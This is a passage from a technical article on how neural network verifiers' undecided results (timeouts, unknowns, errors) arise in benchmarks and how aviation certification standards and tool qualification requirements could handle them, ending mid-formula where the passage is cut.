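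How proposers select instances matters as much. One benchmark uses vision transformers, image classifiers with a more complicated architecture than the networks described so far. Its proposers removed every image for which a CROWN-like method could easily prove the property or an attack found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN left 77 of the remaining 200 instances undecided (38.5%). The share would presumably have been much lower on a random sample of images. Proposers want benchmarks that separate good tools from better ones, so they have reason to leave out easy cases. But an applicant's own list of properties may contain many easy cases.

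A tool's undecided share also depends on which benchmarks it entered. Bright entered only 11 of them. It left 39% of the instances in the whole track undecided, but 15% of the 2,408 instances in those 11 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN left 3.8% of those 2,408 instances undecided.

Whether a verifier can decide a case depends partly on how the network is written, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different verdicts. The Relusplitter benchmark includes networks rewritten into equivalent ones with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 instances of the benchmark, a mixture of original and rewritten networks, but PyRAT left 26 undecided and NeuralSAT left 12.

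### Proofs that nobody refuted

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance, so they accept a "holds" verdict as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The "proved" column therefore counts claims of proof that no other tool refuted.

Under this rule, the competition credited 204 "holds" verdicts from SobolBox, including 115 on ACAS Xu, though none of them could support a claim of proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports "holds" if the extremes it found satisfy the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Even so, its score on ACAS Xu looks respectable beside those of sound verifiers. In a benchmark of image-generating networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 properties, refuted 12 and left 1 undecided, while SobolBox received credit for 9 "holds" verdicts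 and penalties for 2 other answers.

ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may be right, because the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images with easily found counterexamples. For the same reason, as the proposers point out, the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound tool. ACT's other results give grounds for doubt. On CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, it proved only 35 properties where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and the organisers penalized 10 of its answers elsewhere. The undecided share of the vision-transformer benchmark is zero if we trust ACT, but 38.5% if we rely on α,β-CROWN.

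An applicant who chooses a tool by its share of undecided cases could therefore favor an unsound one. That share is useful only once the tool's soundness has been established separately.

### Were the undecided cases true or false?

When a verifier leaves an instance undecided, the correct answer is sometimes already known, or a second tool finds it. Among these instances, the proportion that satisfy the property being checked varies greatly between benchmarks.

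One benchmark consists of logic puzzles encoded as networks, with 50 properties true and 50 false by construction. PyRAT refuted all 50 false properties and proved 39 of the true ones, so the 11 it left undecided were all true. NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, also refuted all 50 false properties but proved none of the true ones, so every case they left undecided was true as well.

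SoundnessBench gave the opposite result. It contains planted counterexamples that the usual gradient search has trouble finding. PyRAT proved 14 of the 60 properties, refuted 7 and left 39 undecided. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45, so at least 38 of PyRAT's 39 undecided properties appear to be false. Hard-to-find counterexamples also occur naturally. α,β-CROWN left one of the certified-training instances discussed below undecided, and Vibecheck found a counterexample for it in 4.2 seconds.

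Undecided cases have no fixed probability of being true. An applicant with 50 of them can't use a figure from the competition to estimate how many are true, but running a second, independently built tool on those 50 would take little extra work.

### ACAS Xu under two time limits

The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per property, which adds up to just under 6 hours for the 186 instances in the current benchmark. The organisers did not base this limit on the difficulty of the properties.

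Many of Reluplex's hours-long proofs would have been timeouts under that limit, even with the same networks and properties. By 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 instances within the limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Vibecheck took less than ten seconds on nearly all of them, so a ten-second limit would have left only one or two undecided.

Other tools had the same 116-second limit and left more instances undecided. CORA left 2, NNV left 9, and n2v left 68. One true property took α,β-CROWN and PyRAT about 13 seconds to prove, Vibecheck 18, NeuralSAT 43 and nnenum 67. The remaining eight tools did not prove it. Whether this property counts as undecided depends on the limit as well as the tool, since NeuralSAT and nnenum would also have left it undecided with a limit of 30 seconds.

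These comparisons reflect improvements in both algorithms and hardware, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Better algorithms clearly account for some of the improvement. Kaulen and colleagues' report includes an example from α,β-CROWN's developers, who more than halved the total running time on one class of control problems by discarding parts of subproblems that cannot contain a violation.

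### Timeouts on 60,000 image-classification tasks

Competition benchmarks are small and selected. Ladner and colleagues describe a much larger and less selective test in the background to one of them, Challenging Certified Training. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, took six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. For each classifier, he ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on all 10,000 local robustness properties from the test set, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

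The networks are seven-layer convolutional networks, in a standard and a wider version, that classify small images from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The perturbation size is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the label.

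| Images and perturbation | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
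| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these tasks took about 830 hours of running time, or nearly five weeks.

The individual figures behind the average differ by more than a factor of ten. In the first pair of networks, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy by almost two percentage points and more than doubled the timeouts. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but there are enough timeouts that resolving them all might reverse that ranking. At the larger perturbation of 8/255, widening barely changed the number of timeouts.

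A low timeout rate also doesn't show that a network is robust. For the standard network at 8/255, the verifier timed out on only 1.34% of the images, so the evidence is nearly complete, but it refuted robustness for more than a third of the images that the network had classified correctly.

Kaulen then built the competition benchmark by sampling ten properties per network according to how long they had taken in the original experiment. Of the sampled properties, 30% had timed out in that experiment, compared with 5% of the full set. In the competition, where time limits averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 instances (36.7%) undecided. No tool decided 21 of those 22. The verifier's undecided share on the same six networks was therefore 5% or 37%, depending mainly on how the properties were chosen and partly on the time limit.

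These are also close to ideal conditions for a verifier, because the networks were trained to be provably robust. Kaulen concluded that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this line of work, since better-trained networks are of limited use if nobody can establish their guarantees with reasonable computing resources.

### Verifiers that read the C code

All the tools described so far analyze a mathematical description of the network. An aircraft would run compiled code with rounded arithmetic, and differences in rounding can invalidate a proof about the idealized network. Manino and colleagues therefore tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on C code from neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The expected verdict is safe for 450 programs and unsafe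 for 462. Each run could use up to 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory.

Across 7,296 runs, the tools returned 793 correct verdicts (11%), 225 wrong ones (3%) and 6,278 undecided ones (86%). Unlike the competition's tables, the published results break the undecided verdicts down by type:

| Type of undecided verdict | Runs | Share of undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 2,704 | 43% |
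| Out of memory | 1,059 | 17% |
| Unknown | 1,361 | 22% |
| Error | 1,154 | 18% |

The true share of timeouts is higher than 43%, because some tools return an error code when they run out of time. CBMC, one of the eight tools, does this routinely and accounts for 340 of the errors. Several tools also return "unknown" or "error" when a program uses a mathematical function they don't support, such as an exponential, and this explains many of those verdicts. One tool, 2LS, returned "unknown" for 894 of the 912 programs and timed out on only 4, so a longer limit would have reduced its 98% undecided share by less than half a percentage point.

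Size was the main obstacle for the others. The tools did best on single layers, where they answered 42% of cases correctly on average. Two groups of programs, with 331 properties in total, came from networks used in an earlier VNN-COMP. On these, CBMC gave 80 correct verdicts and the other seven tools gave none.

Manino and colleagues also supplied the missing mathematical functions as C code. On the 180 programs that use these functions, CPAChecker went from no definite verdicts to 27, but most of the 27 were wrong. CBMC dropped from 169 definite verdicts to 57. Nearly all the verdicts it lost had been wrong, and it kept almost all of its correct ones, so it became much more trustworthy even though it left more programs undecided.

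The share of undecided cases does not reliably fall as a tool matures. The 2024 version of ESBMC left 750 of the 912 programs undecided and gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version left 671 undecided but gave 10 wrong verdicts. The 2026 version again gave no wrong verdicts, but left 798 undecided. An applicant who updated the verifier between two certification runs could therefore lose proofs even if the network had not changed.

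## What standards and earlier formal tools say about inconclusive results

The undecided share depends on many choices, and no published acceptable figure, such as 1% or 5%, is known in either the aviation standards or the international standard on formal methods for neural networks. The existing guidance does help with whether applicants may use a method that sometimes gives no answer, and what they still have to do when it gives none.

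### DO-333 and the objectives that stay open

DO-333 requires a sound method, but Cofer names no matching requirement that the method be complete. Such a requirement would rule out abstract interpretation, a family of methods that replace a program's exact behaviour with an over-approximation, because these methods are incomplete by design. (Bound propagation is the same idea applied to networks.)

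Yet companies sell abstract-interpretation tools for use under DO-333. AbsInt makes Astrée, an analyser for C code, and its *Relation to safety standards* covers DO-333 and explains how the company's qualification kits supply the data that DO-330 requires. MathWorks presents its analyser, Polyspace Code Prover, as a way to meet DO-333 objectives. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* describes a kit that contains qualification plans, tool operational requirements, test cases and references that support the soundness of the formal methods. The listed contents include nothing on completeness, so an applicant can reasonably assume that an incomplete verifier is admissible.

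An applicant whose proof attempt fails still has to meet the objectives. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that a supplement such as DO-333 adapts the core guidance and does not stand alone. DO-178C specifies what an applicant must achieve but not which technique to use, so the applicant can turn to testing, review or another kind of analysis.

The purpose of tool qualification supports the same conclusion. Cofer describes it as ensuring that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it eliminates, reduces or automates. Suppose the applicant wants the 1,000 properties to replace a set of robustness tests. A qualified verifier meets that standard for the 940 proved properties, but it gives little or no confidence in the 50 undecided ones, so the applicant still has to run the tests for those. This default needs no threshold because it applies to each property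 separately. It is an inference from the purpose of qualification, not a quotation from DO-333.

Testing is a weaker fallback for networks than for ordinary code. Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs, and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Poor coverage means that they need more tests or have missed a requirement. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argues that this check doesn't work for networks because full coverage is too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor gaps in the requirements or the training data.

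The two-ReLU network from earlier shows why. Both ReLUs are off at $x = -1$ and on at $x = 1$, so testing those two inputs gives full coverage by one obvious measure. Neither test falls between 0 and 0.5, where only $a$ is on.

An applicant who tests the 50 undecided properties therefore needs another argument that the tests are sufficient. Authorities care a good deal about that argument. In Cofer's example of certification evidence, an applicant who has run 1,000 tests with a tool explains why 1,000 are enough and gives the results last, "almost incidentally".

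None of this was written for neural networks. Even for conventional software, NASA expected formal methods to require guidance beyond DO-333, so in 2012 it commissioned the study that produced *DO-333 Case Studies*.

### The third outcome in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is a standard for any industry, and its second part deals with formal methods. Its introduction describes the classical approach. Engineers build a model of all the system's possible behaviours, state a requirement mathematically, and apply a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

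That makes the third outcome official, but the clause that defines the robustness criteria contains no rule for it. The clause covers four kinds of criteria. Stability concerns whether the output stays the same when inputs change, and sensitivity how much it varies. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. Reachability concerns which states a system can enter when the network controls it over many steps.

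For a stability criterion, the developer must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. A sensitivity criterion must include thresholds, but these limit how far the output may move, not how many results may be inconclusive. ISO/IEC do provide for disagreement among experts about relevance. The protocol for comparing networks should include a way to resolve it, such as a vote.

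ISO/IEC define a stability criterion as one that establishes whether a property holds within a domain. An inconclusive run does not establish this, so on a plain reading the developer has not yet assessed the criterion. That reading is sensible for a single property but awkward when developers use such criteria to compare networks. ISO/IEC allow these comparisons if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective.

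Those conditions don't account for undecided cases. Kaulen's standard and wide CIFAR-10 networks met all three at a perturbation of 2/255, but it was still unclear which network was more robust because of the timeouts. The conditions also don't require the same verifier or time limit, and a difference in either could change the result.

ISO/IEC also allow two forms of question, and the choice affects what an applicant has left after a timeout. An applicant can ask whether the output's variation stays under a threshold (the closed form) or what the largest domain is in which the network is stable (the open-ended form). At one ACAS Xu point, Reluplex proved robustness within seconds for $\delta = 0.01$ but needed hours for $\delta = 0.1$. With a one-hour limit, an applicant who asked only about 0.1 would have had only a timeout, while one who asked for the largest provable $\delta$ and worked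 upwards from small values would have had a proof for at least 0.01.

For reachability, developers can similarly use formal methods to find the set of starting states from which the network satisfies the criterion, leaving out any state the tool cannot settle. In both cases, the inconclusive result leads to a smaller claim that is true but may not be enough if the aircraft's sensors can be wrong by 0.1.

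### EASA's objectives and the ForMuLA project

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) sets objectives for trained components and is the basis for future European rules. The US regulator, the FAA, has also issued initial guidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying a network for ACAS Xu, summarizes the resulting demands: quantified bounds on generalization, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the network is stable and robust across the entire operational design domain (the conditions engineers designed the system for), including edge and corner cases.

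EASA requires evidence across the entire domain, which does not obviously allow any part of it to remain undecided. But EASA does not require proofs, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on which tools and methods applicants should use to meet the objectives. Applicants therefore know what to demonstrate but have no official criterion for when a partial demonstration is enough.

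EASA has explored the question in two research projects. *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the first, a collaboration with Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground, so they have more time to notice an error than a pilot using a collision avoidance system would.

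The project team used formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Cofer adds that the properties included monotonicity, meaning that the output moves in only one direction as an input increases. For example, stronger signs of wear on a bearing should not lengthen its estimated life. The same use case was also used as a benchmark in the verification competition.

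EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in the concept paper. Its summary names one challenge, which is that the tools' scalability and applicability need further development before they can be used for machine learning generally. It gives no count of undecided runs and no rule for handling them. EASA evidently regarded them as a limitation for researchers to reduce, which is reasonable for a feasibility study, but an applicant with a deadline still has to deal with those that remain.

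### How the MLEAP consortium handled inconclusive evidence

ForMuLA contributed to a larger project, MLEAP. EASA commissioned MLEAP from Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells a formal analysis tool for neural networks. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) studied three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and ACAS Xu.

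The consortium found that, with present technology, most verifiable stability and robustness properties are local, except for networks with few inputs. It judged that formal methods give stronger guarantees than statistical ones but are often limited in what they can prove over the input space. It advised combining formal, statistical and empirical methods to cover as much of that space as is practical, but set no minimum for the part that formal methods must cover.

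In one experiment, the consortium counted successful stability verifications for different perturbation sizes and kinds of over-approximation. This is a natural way to compare approximations, but for certification it has a similar drawback to the competition's scoring, because it groups all other outcomes together.

The project also got inconclusive results from generalization bounds, which are mathematical limits on the gap between a network's performance on its developers' data and on new data. The consortium obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but called the bounds for deep networks inconclusive. It recommended adding other evidence, including statistical hypothesis tests, simulation of varied scenarios and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction attaches a range or set of plausible answers to each output, with a stated error rate.

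This is probably the closest public example of how European specialists would treat an undecided property. They counted the inconclusive bound neither for nor against the network. The parallel is imperfect because a loose generalization bound weakens a statistical claim about average performance, while a network with an undecided property may have a specific dangerous input that average performance would not reveal.

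For a network that is right 95% of the time, the MLEAP Consortium asks how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed and whether monitoring elsewhere in the system can catch them, since both affect safety. The applicant's 50 undecided properties are also 5% of the total, so the same questions apply. It matters whether those properties are scattered across routine cruising flight or all concern a close head-on encounter.

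The report contains its contractors' opinions and does not bind EASA. It may still influence the rules, because EASA expects the findings to support its AI rulemaking task, RMT.0742, and its participation in developing industry standards.

### The unfinished industry standard

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, a US-based standards body, is writing the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 for machine learning in aircraft. The standard was still under development when Dmitrii Kirov of Collins Aerospace described it in a keynote at the DATE 2026 conference (Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*), so an applicant cannot yet cite it as a settled basis for approval.

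Cofer outlined the process in 2023, when the document was called AS6983. Developers first define the operational design domain, prepare representative data and train the model. They then verify the trained model by showing that it has no unintended behaviour, which covers generalization, stability and robustness. Next they implement the model by traditional methods, and last they show that the installed version preserves the trained model's properties. Formal verification fits mainly into the second stage, but an undecided property also affects the last one, because developers can't show that the installed version preserves a property they never established.

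The outline sets no acceptable share of undecided results. For networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, Cofer thinks applicants could justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data. Cofer would support such networks up to Level A. An applicant with such a network could prove most properties and cover the undecided ones with dense tests.

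In 2023, Cofer thought that complex networks could not yet satisfy these objectives. Verifiers have improved much since then, but image classifiers still accounted for most of the cases that the winner of the 2026 competition left undecided. The distinction between simple and complex networks therefore remains a useful guide to where undecided verdicts will cause problems. At Level D, where failures have minor effects, Cofer suggests treating the network as a black box and testing it against its requirements. An undecided verdict would matter little there because the applicant would not be relying on proofs.

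### Two simulated qualifications

Official texts contain little about inconclusive results, so earlier formal tools are the better guide. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA funded two studies that simulated the qualification of formal tools under DO-330, and it published the case-study documents for authorities and applicants to consult.

NASA's first study, led by Rockwell Collins, was about the model checker Kind 2. Engineers give Kind 2 a model of a system that reacts to inputs step by step, such as the logic that switches an autopilot between modes, and properties that should hold at every step. Its developers say that for each property it outputs either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that makes the property false.

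In practice there is a third possibility, for much the same reason as with networks. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and doubles at every step. It stays at 0, so it never exceeds 10. A standard technique, $k$-induction, checks this property for the first $k$ steps, then tries to prove that any $k$ consecutive values at or below 10 must lead to another value at or below 10. If the variable can take fractional values, the second part fails for every $k$, because a sequence starting at $10/2^{k-1}$ reaches 10 at its $k$th value and then jumps to 20.

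The program never reaches any of those values, but $k$-induction alone doesn't rule them out, just as bound propagation didn't rule out the impossible combination $a = 0.75$, $b = 0$. Kind 2 runs several proof engines, and one of them may supply the missing fact that the variable is always 0. But no tool can succeed on every system with infinitely many states, so some runs will end without an answer.

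If a user copied the two-outcome description into the tool operational requirements (TOR), a run that timed out would either breach the requirements or fall outside the cases that the qualification tests cover. NASA's summary of the study focuses on obstacles to qualification and ways around them, and doesn't mention runs that end without an answer.

Wagner and colleagues considered qualifying a separate proof checker in place of Kind 2, an approach that handles inconclusive runs fairly well. A run without an answer produces no certificate, the written proof that the checker reads. If the applicant claims only those properties whose certificates the qualified checker has accepted, then a timeout, a crash or a mislabelled log entry just results in a missing certificate, which is harmless. The same approach would work for any neural network verifier that can write checkable proofs, though it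 doesn't help the applicant find out why a certificate is missing.

NASA's second study, led by Kestrel Technology, simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, another model checker, and CodeHawk, an abstract-interpretation tool. *CodeHawk Sound Static Analysis through Customization* (Sipma, 2009) describes an early version of CodeHawk that looked for buffer overflows, where a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for a variable. It was designed never to miss a real overflow (no false negatives), and it sorted its findings into errors, warnings and safe conditions.

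The warnings correspond to undecided verdicts. The tool reports them as part of its normal output, which is an advantage over a tool that is meant to return only two outcomes. Sipma addressed imprecision by customizing the analyser for the program being analysed, and one of the case studies was a version customized for Boeing.

Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, in *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, describe the second study's three tasks, which were to assess soundness problems in three categories of formal tool, simulate the two qualifications, and find ways to reduce risk when engineers run such tools in a chain. The first task again concerns soundness, and there is no equivalent task for completeness. Chains matter for undecided verdicts because a timeout could be mistaken for "no violation found" each time a result passes from one tool to the next.

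*ESBMC* (2026) surveys the C-code verifier whose undecided count fell and then rose again between versions. It describes DO-330 as requiring a TOR that states the tool's intended behaviour and "coverage boundaries", a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and control over which version developers use. A coverage boundary such as "fully connected networks with ReLUs only" is easy to write down in advance, but it is harder to specify which runs will time out, because that depends on the individual property. According to the survey, each release that changes the tool's capabilities may also require requalification, which at least gives the applicant a chance to notice if an update can no longer prove some properties that the previous version could.

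### Alarms in ordinary code

Static analysers, which examine a program without running it, have produced undecided results in industrial use for many years. Polyspace Code Prover marks each operation it checks with a colour. Green means the tool has proved the operation free of certain run-time errors, red means the operation fails, and grey means the program can never reach it. Orange means the tool has proved neither safety nor failure. Astrée reports unproved operations as alarms.

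Suppose a program sets $a = b + 1$, where $b$ lies between 0 and 10, and then divides 100 by $a - b$. An analyser that tracks only the range of each variable finds that $a$ lies between 1 and 11, so $a - b$ lies between $-9$ and 11. Because that range includes 0, the tool must warn of a possible division by zero. An engineer can easily see from the first assignment that the difference is always 1.

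The tool lost the connection between $a$ and $b$, as interval bounds did in the two-ReLU network. Unlike in the network, a person can restore the connection here by reading the program. The alarm identifies one operation and the error that might occur there, and the engineer then looks for a reason it can't. A typical Astrée alarm warns that the program may read a byte at offset 10 of a variable 10 bytes long. The valid offsets run from 0 to 9, so the engineer knows to look for whatever limits the index.

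If the engineer finds that the alarm is false, they can record the reason or raise the analyser's precision around that code until the alarm disappears. If the alarm is real, someone corrects the code. If reading the code doesn't settle it, the team can write tests aimed at that operation. Each alarm stays open until somebody has dealt with it, even if only a small percentage of operations raise one, because any remaining alarm could be a real overflow.

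### Where the precedents fail for networks

The practice of closing each item individually carries over to networks, as does local tuning, but the review mostly does not. Splitting a region or using a tighter relaxation on one difficult property is much like raising an analyser's precision around one piece of code.

In the division example, the engineer could recognize the line $a = b + 1$ as somebody's decision. Cofer points out that a trained network's layers, neurons and weights, and the individual lines of code that implement it, don't represent design choices that anyone can trace to a requirement. An engineer can work out by hand why $y$ never exceeds 0.5 with two ReLUs, but nobody can read the weights of an ACAS Xu network, which has 300, and explain why an unproved property must be true.

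Engineers can still judge how much an undecided region matters if its inputs have a meaning. If the verifier reaches no verdict on encounters in which the intruder is ahead, close and approaching, engineers know the region is dangerous and can run simulations there. ISO/IEC note that collision avoidance allows global properties because its inputs have a meaning, and that meaningful limits are harder to define where individual inputs have none. For example, if a region consists of small changes to each pixel of a photograph, a reviewer can look at the original photograph but not at the whole region.

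Testing is limited by the size of these regions. An analyser's alarm may depend on one index with eleven possible values, and a team can try them all. A grid of 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has $10^{10}$ points, which a computer can still test for a small network. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and trying two settings of each would take about $10^{925}$ tests. Even the five-input grid leaves the inputs between its points untested. For some simple systems, Cofer suggests rounding every input to a value in the training data, so that the network never receives anything else. Exhaustive testing can then replace a missing proof.

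Correcting a fault is also harder in a network. A programmer can fix an array index by changing a line or two, but retraining a network to remove one bad region changes weights throughout, and all 940 proofs apply only to the old weights. The applicant has to run the verifier again, and it may time out on a property it proved last time.

Unlike a network verifier, an analyser also takes its list of checks from the program, examining every division and every array access. If no alarms remain, all those operations are safe. A network verifier checks only the properties the applicant has written. If the applicant split the input region of each of the 940 proved properties in two, the total would rise to 1,940 and the undecided share would fall from 5% to 2.6%, although nobody would have learned anything new about the network.

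A study of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, in which Cofer took part, ran into the same limit. Using the verifier Marabou, the researchers established that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that at the minimum distance the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder, which was unintended. Both results were definite, but Cofer's summary still listed coverage of the input space as an open question.

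## Writing undecided verdicts into tool operational requirements

An undecided verdict is not a claim about the network, so it can't be false. But something between the verifier and the certification file could change it to "holds". If that happened to one of the applicant's 50 undecided properties, the file would list 941 proofs instead of 940, nobody would test or simulate that property again, and a real fault could reach the aircraft. Recording a proof as undecided would only create extra work.

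There seems to be no published case of an applicant submitting a timeout as a proof, but public code and documentation contain most of what would be needed for this to happen.

### How a missing answer can become a proof

Programs usually store a verdict as a number. In Triton, a library that analyses compiled programs, the file *solverEnums.hpp* assigns 0 to "unsat", 1 to "sat", and the next three numbers to timeout, out of memory and unknown. Programs often fill new memory with zeros, so with this numbering a verdict that no code has set would read as "unsat", which in network verification means that the property holds. Triton is not a network verifier, and nothing suggests that it makes this mistake. The same file's list of available solvers is safer because it reserves 0 for "invalid".

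Exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, carry a similar risk. alabsystems' *ny*, an early-stage open-source verifier, returns 0 for a proof, 1 for a refutation, 2 for "unknown" and 3 for a timeout. But almost every program returns 0 when it finishes normally. If an engineer sends ny's output through a second program that saves a log, the command shell by default returns the second program's exit code instead of ny's. If the log saves successfully, that code is 0, and a script that reads it records a proof even if ny timed out.

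Other scripts search the printed text. *Add support for the prover alpha-beta-CROWN* (Le Gall, 2023) connects α,β-CROWN to CAISAR, a platform that can send one property to several verifiers. CAISAR recognizes a proof by a line that starts with "Result: safe" and a timeout by a line that starts with "Time out!!!!!!!!". A search for "safe" alone would also match "unsafe". But the rule depends on exact wording, which the verifier's developers may change. The version check in the same patch looks for the word "dummy" instead of a version number. Wording can vary even within one release. The ny documentation lists "falsified" as an answer, but its example prints "VIOLATED".

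If a verifier crashes before it writes its result file, and the file from an earlier run is still in the folder, the script will read the old verdict.

An interrupted search is harder to notice. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes PyRAT's branch and bound as a loop over a list of unsettled input regions. Each pass takes a region off the list and analyses it. If the result is "unknown", the region is split and its pieces go back on the list. Once the list is empty without a violation, the property counts as proved. For the two-ReLU network from earlier, the list starts with only $[-1, 1]$, so it is empty as soon as the program takes that region off, before anything has been proved. If the analysis then runs out of memory, and the surrounding code catches the error and carries on, the loop will end with an empty list and the verifier will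 report a proof. Nothing suggests that PyRAT has this fault, but any verifier built on such a loop needs a safeguard against it.

The simplest mistake is a misleading summary of results from software that works correctly. In an example from MathWorks' documentation for the MATLAB function *verifyNetworkRobustness*, the function checks 500 images of handwritten digits and returns 38 "verified", 0 "violated" and 462 "unproven". If a summary reported only the number of violations, a reader could take the zero to mean that all 500 images had passed.

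### What current tools report

The same verifier can word its verdicts differently depending on how an engineer runs it. α,β-CROWN has at least three sets of terms: the printed text that Le Gall's patch recognizes, the Python interface terms documented in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), and the terms MathWorks documents for use from MATLAB.

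| Tool and interface | Property holds | Property is false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, printed text in 2023 | "safe" | "unsafe" | "unknown", "Time out!!!!!!!!" |
| α,β-CROWN, Python | "verified" | "falsified" | "unknown" |
| α,β-CROWN, MATLAB | "verified" | "violated" | "unproven" |
| PyRAT | "True" | "False" | "Unknown", "Timeout" |
| ny, exit codes | 0 | 1 | 2, 3 |

The Python interface lets users set a time limit but has no separate result for a timeout, so a run that reaches the limit presumably returns "unknown". The applicant then cannot tell whether more time might help, which is what they most need to know. MATLAB summaries for some networks have a fourth row, "&lt;undefined&gt;". MathWorks defines it only for class-by-class results, where it marks the comparison of a class with itself.

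Some wrappers also change the recorded running times. CTRAIN, a library for training robust networks, runs α,β-CROWN with a default limit of 600 seconds and multiplies the running time by 10 if the run times out. Research comparisons commonly penalize timeouts this way, but a log may then show 6,000 seconds for a run that lasted 600.

NNV's verdicts need more than a one-word explanation. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first searches for counterexamples with a fixed number of samples, then tries increasingly precise methods until it proves the property or runs out of time. For larger networks it also has a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a "holds" from that method is a different kind of claim from one based on NNV's exact analysis.

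Marabou can keep running after a query times out. In one mode, it splits the query into simpler ones, raises the time limit and tries again. A script that treated the first timeout in the log as the result would record a verdict before the run had finished.

The tools also differ in how users state a property. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, only let users ask whether some input satisfies a condition, so they had to negate their property by hand. Suppose a user wants to check that $y \ge 0.7$ for every input of the two-ReLU network, but forgets to negate it. The verifier correctly answers "unsat", because $y$ never exceeds 0.5 and so no input gives $y \ge 0.7$. The user reads this as a proof of a property that is false for every input. With the Python interface for α,β-CROWN, users state the condition they want to hold,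 so engineers who move between the two can easily reverse a property.

### A model set of requirements

At TQL-5, the level that normally applies here, the evidence consists of tests against the tool operational requirements (TOR), so nobody has to test behaviour that the TOR omits. The requirements below are inferred from this, and none of them appears in DO-330.

1. For each instance, the tool shall report "holds", "violated" or "undecided", and nothing else.
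2. The tool shall report "holds" only after it has proved the property on subproblems that together cover the whole input region.
3. The tool shall report "violated" only with an input that meets the input condition and breaks the output condition when a named reference program runs the network on it.
4. If a run ends in any other way, the tool shall report "undecided" with a cause from a fixed list.
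5. The tool shall read all time, memory and search limits from a settings file and copy every setting into the result.
6. For each undecided instance, the tool shall export the open subproblems and the best bound it has proved.
7. The tool shall return exactly one verdict for each instance submitted, under that instance's identifier.

In the tool operational requirements (TOR), "the tool" has to include the scripts that start the verifier and record its output. Most of the hazards above arise in those scripts, and a script that turns raw output into a list of verdicts could hide an error just as the verifier could. If the TOR covered only the verifier, the applicant would have to qualify the scripts separately or check their output by hand.

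A closed list of verdicts protects against unexpected output. If a new release prints "safe (probabilistic)", the script should record "undecided, unrecognized output" rather than choose the nearest match. It also helps if no verdict's name contains another's, because a careless text search for "proven" would match "unproven" and could record an undecided verdict as a proof. The requirement does not allow a fourth verdict such as "probably holds". A result from conformal prediction may be useful evidence, but here it counts as undecided, and the applicant can present the statistical claim separately.

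The rule for "holds" addresses the interrupted search. An empty list of open subproblems is not enough, because the program may have lost one. A simple count catches this. Each split replaces one subproblem with $k$ smaller ones, so after $s$ splits there must be

$$1 + s(k - 1)$$

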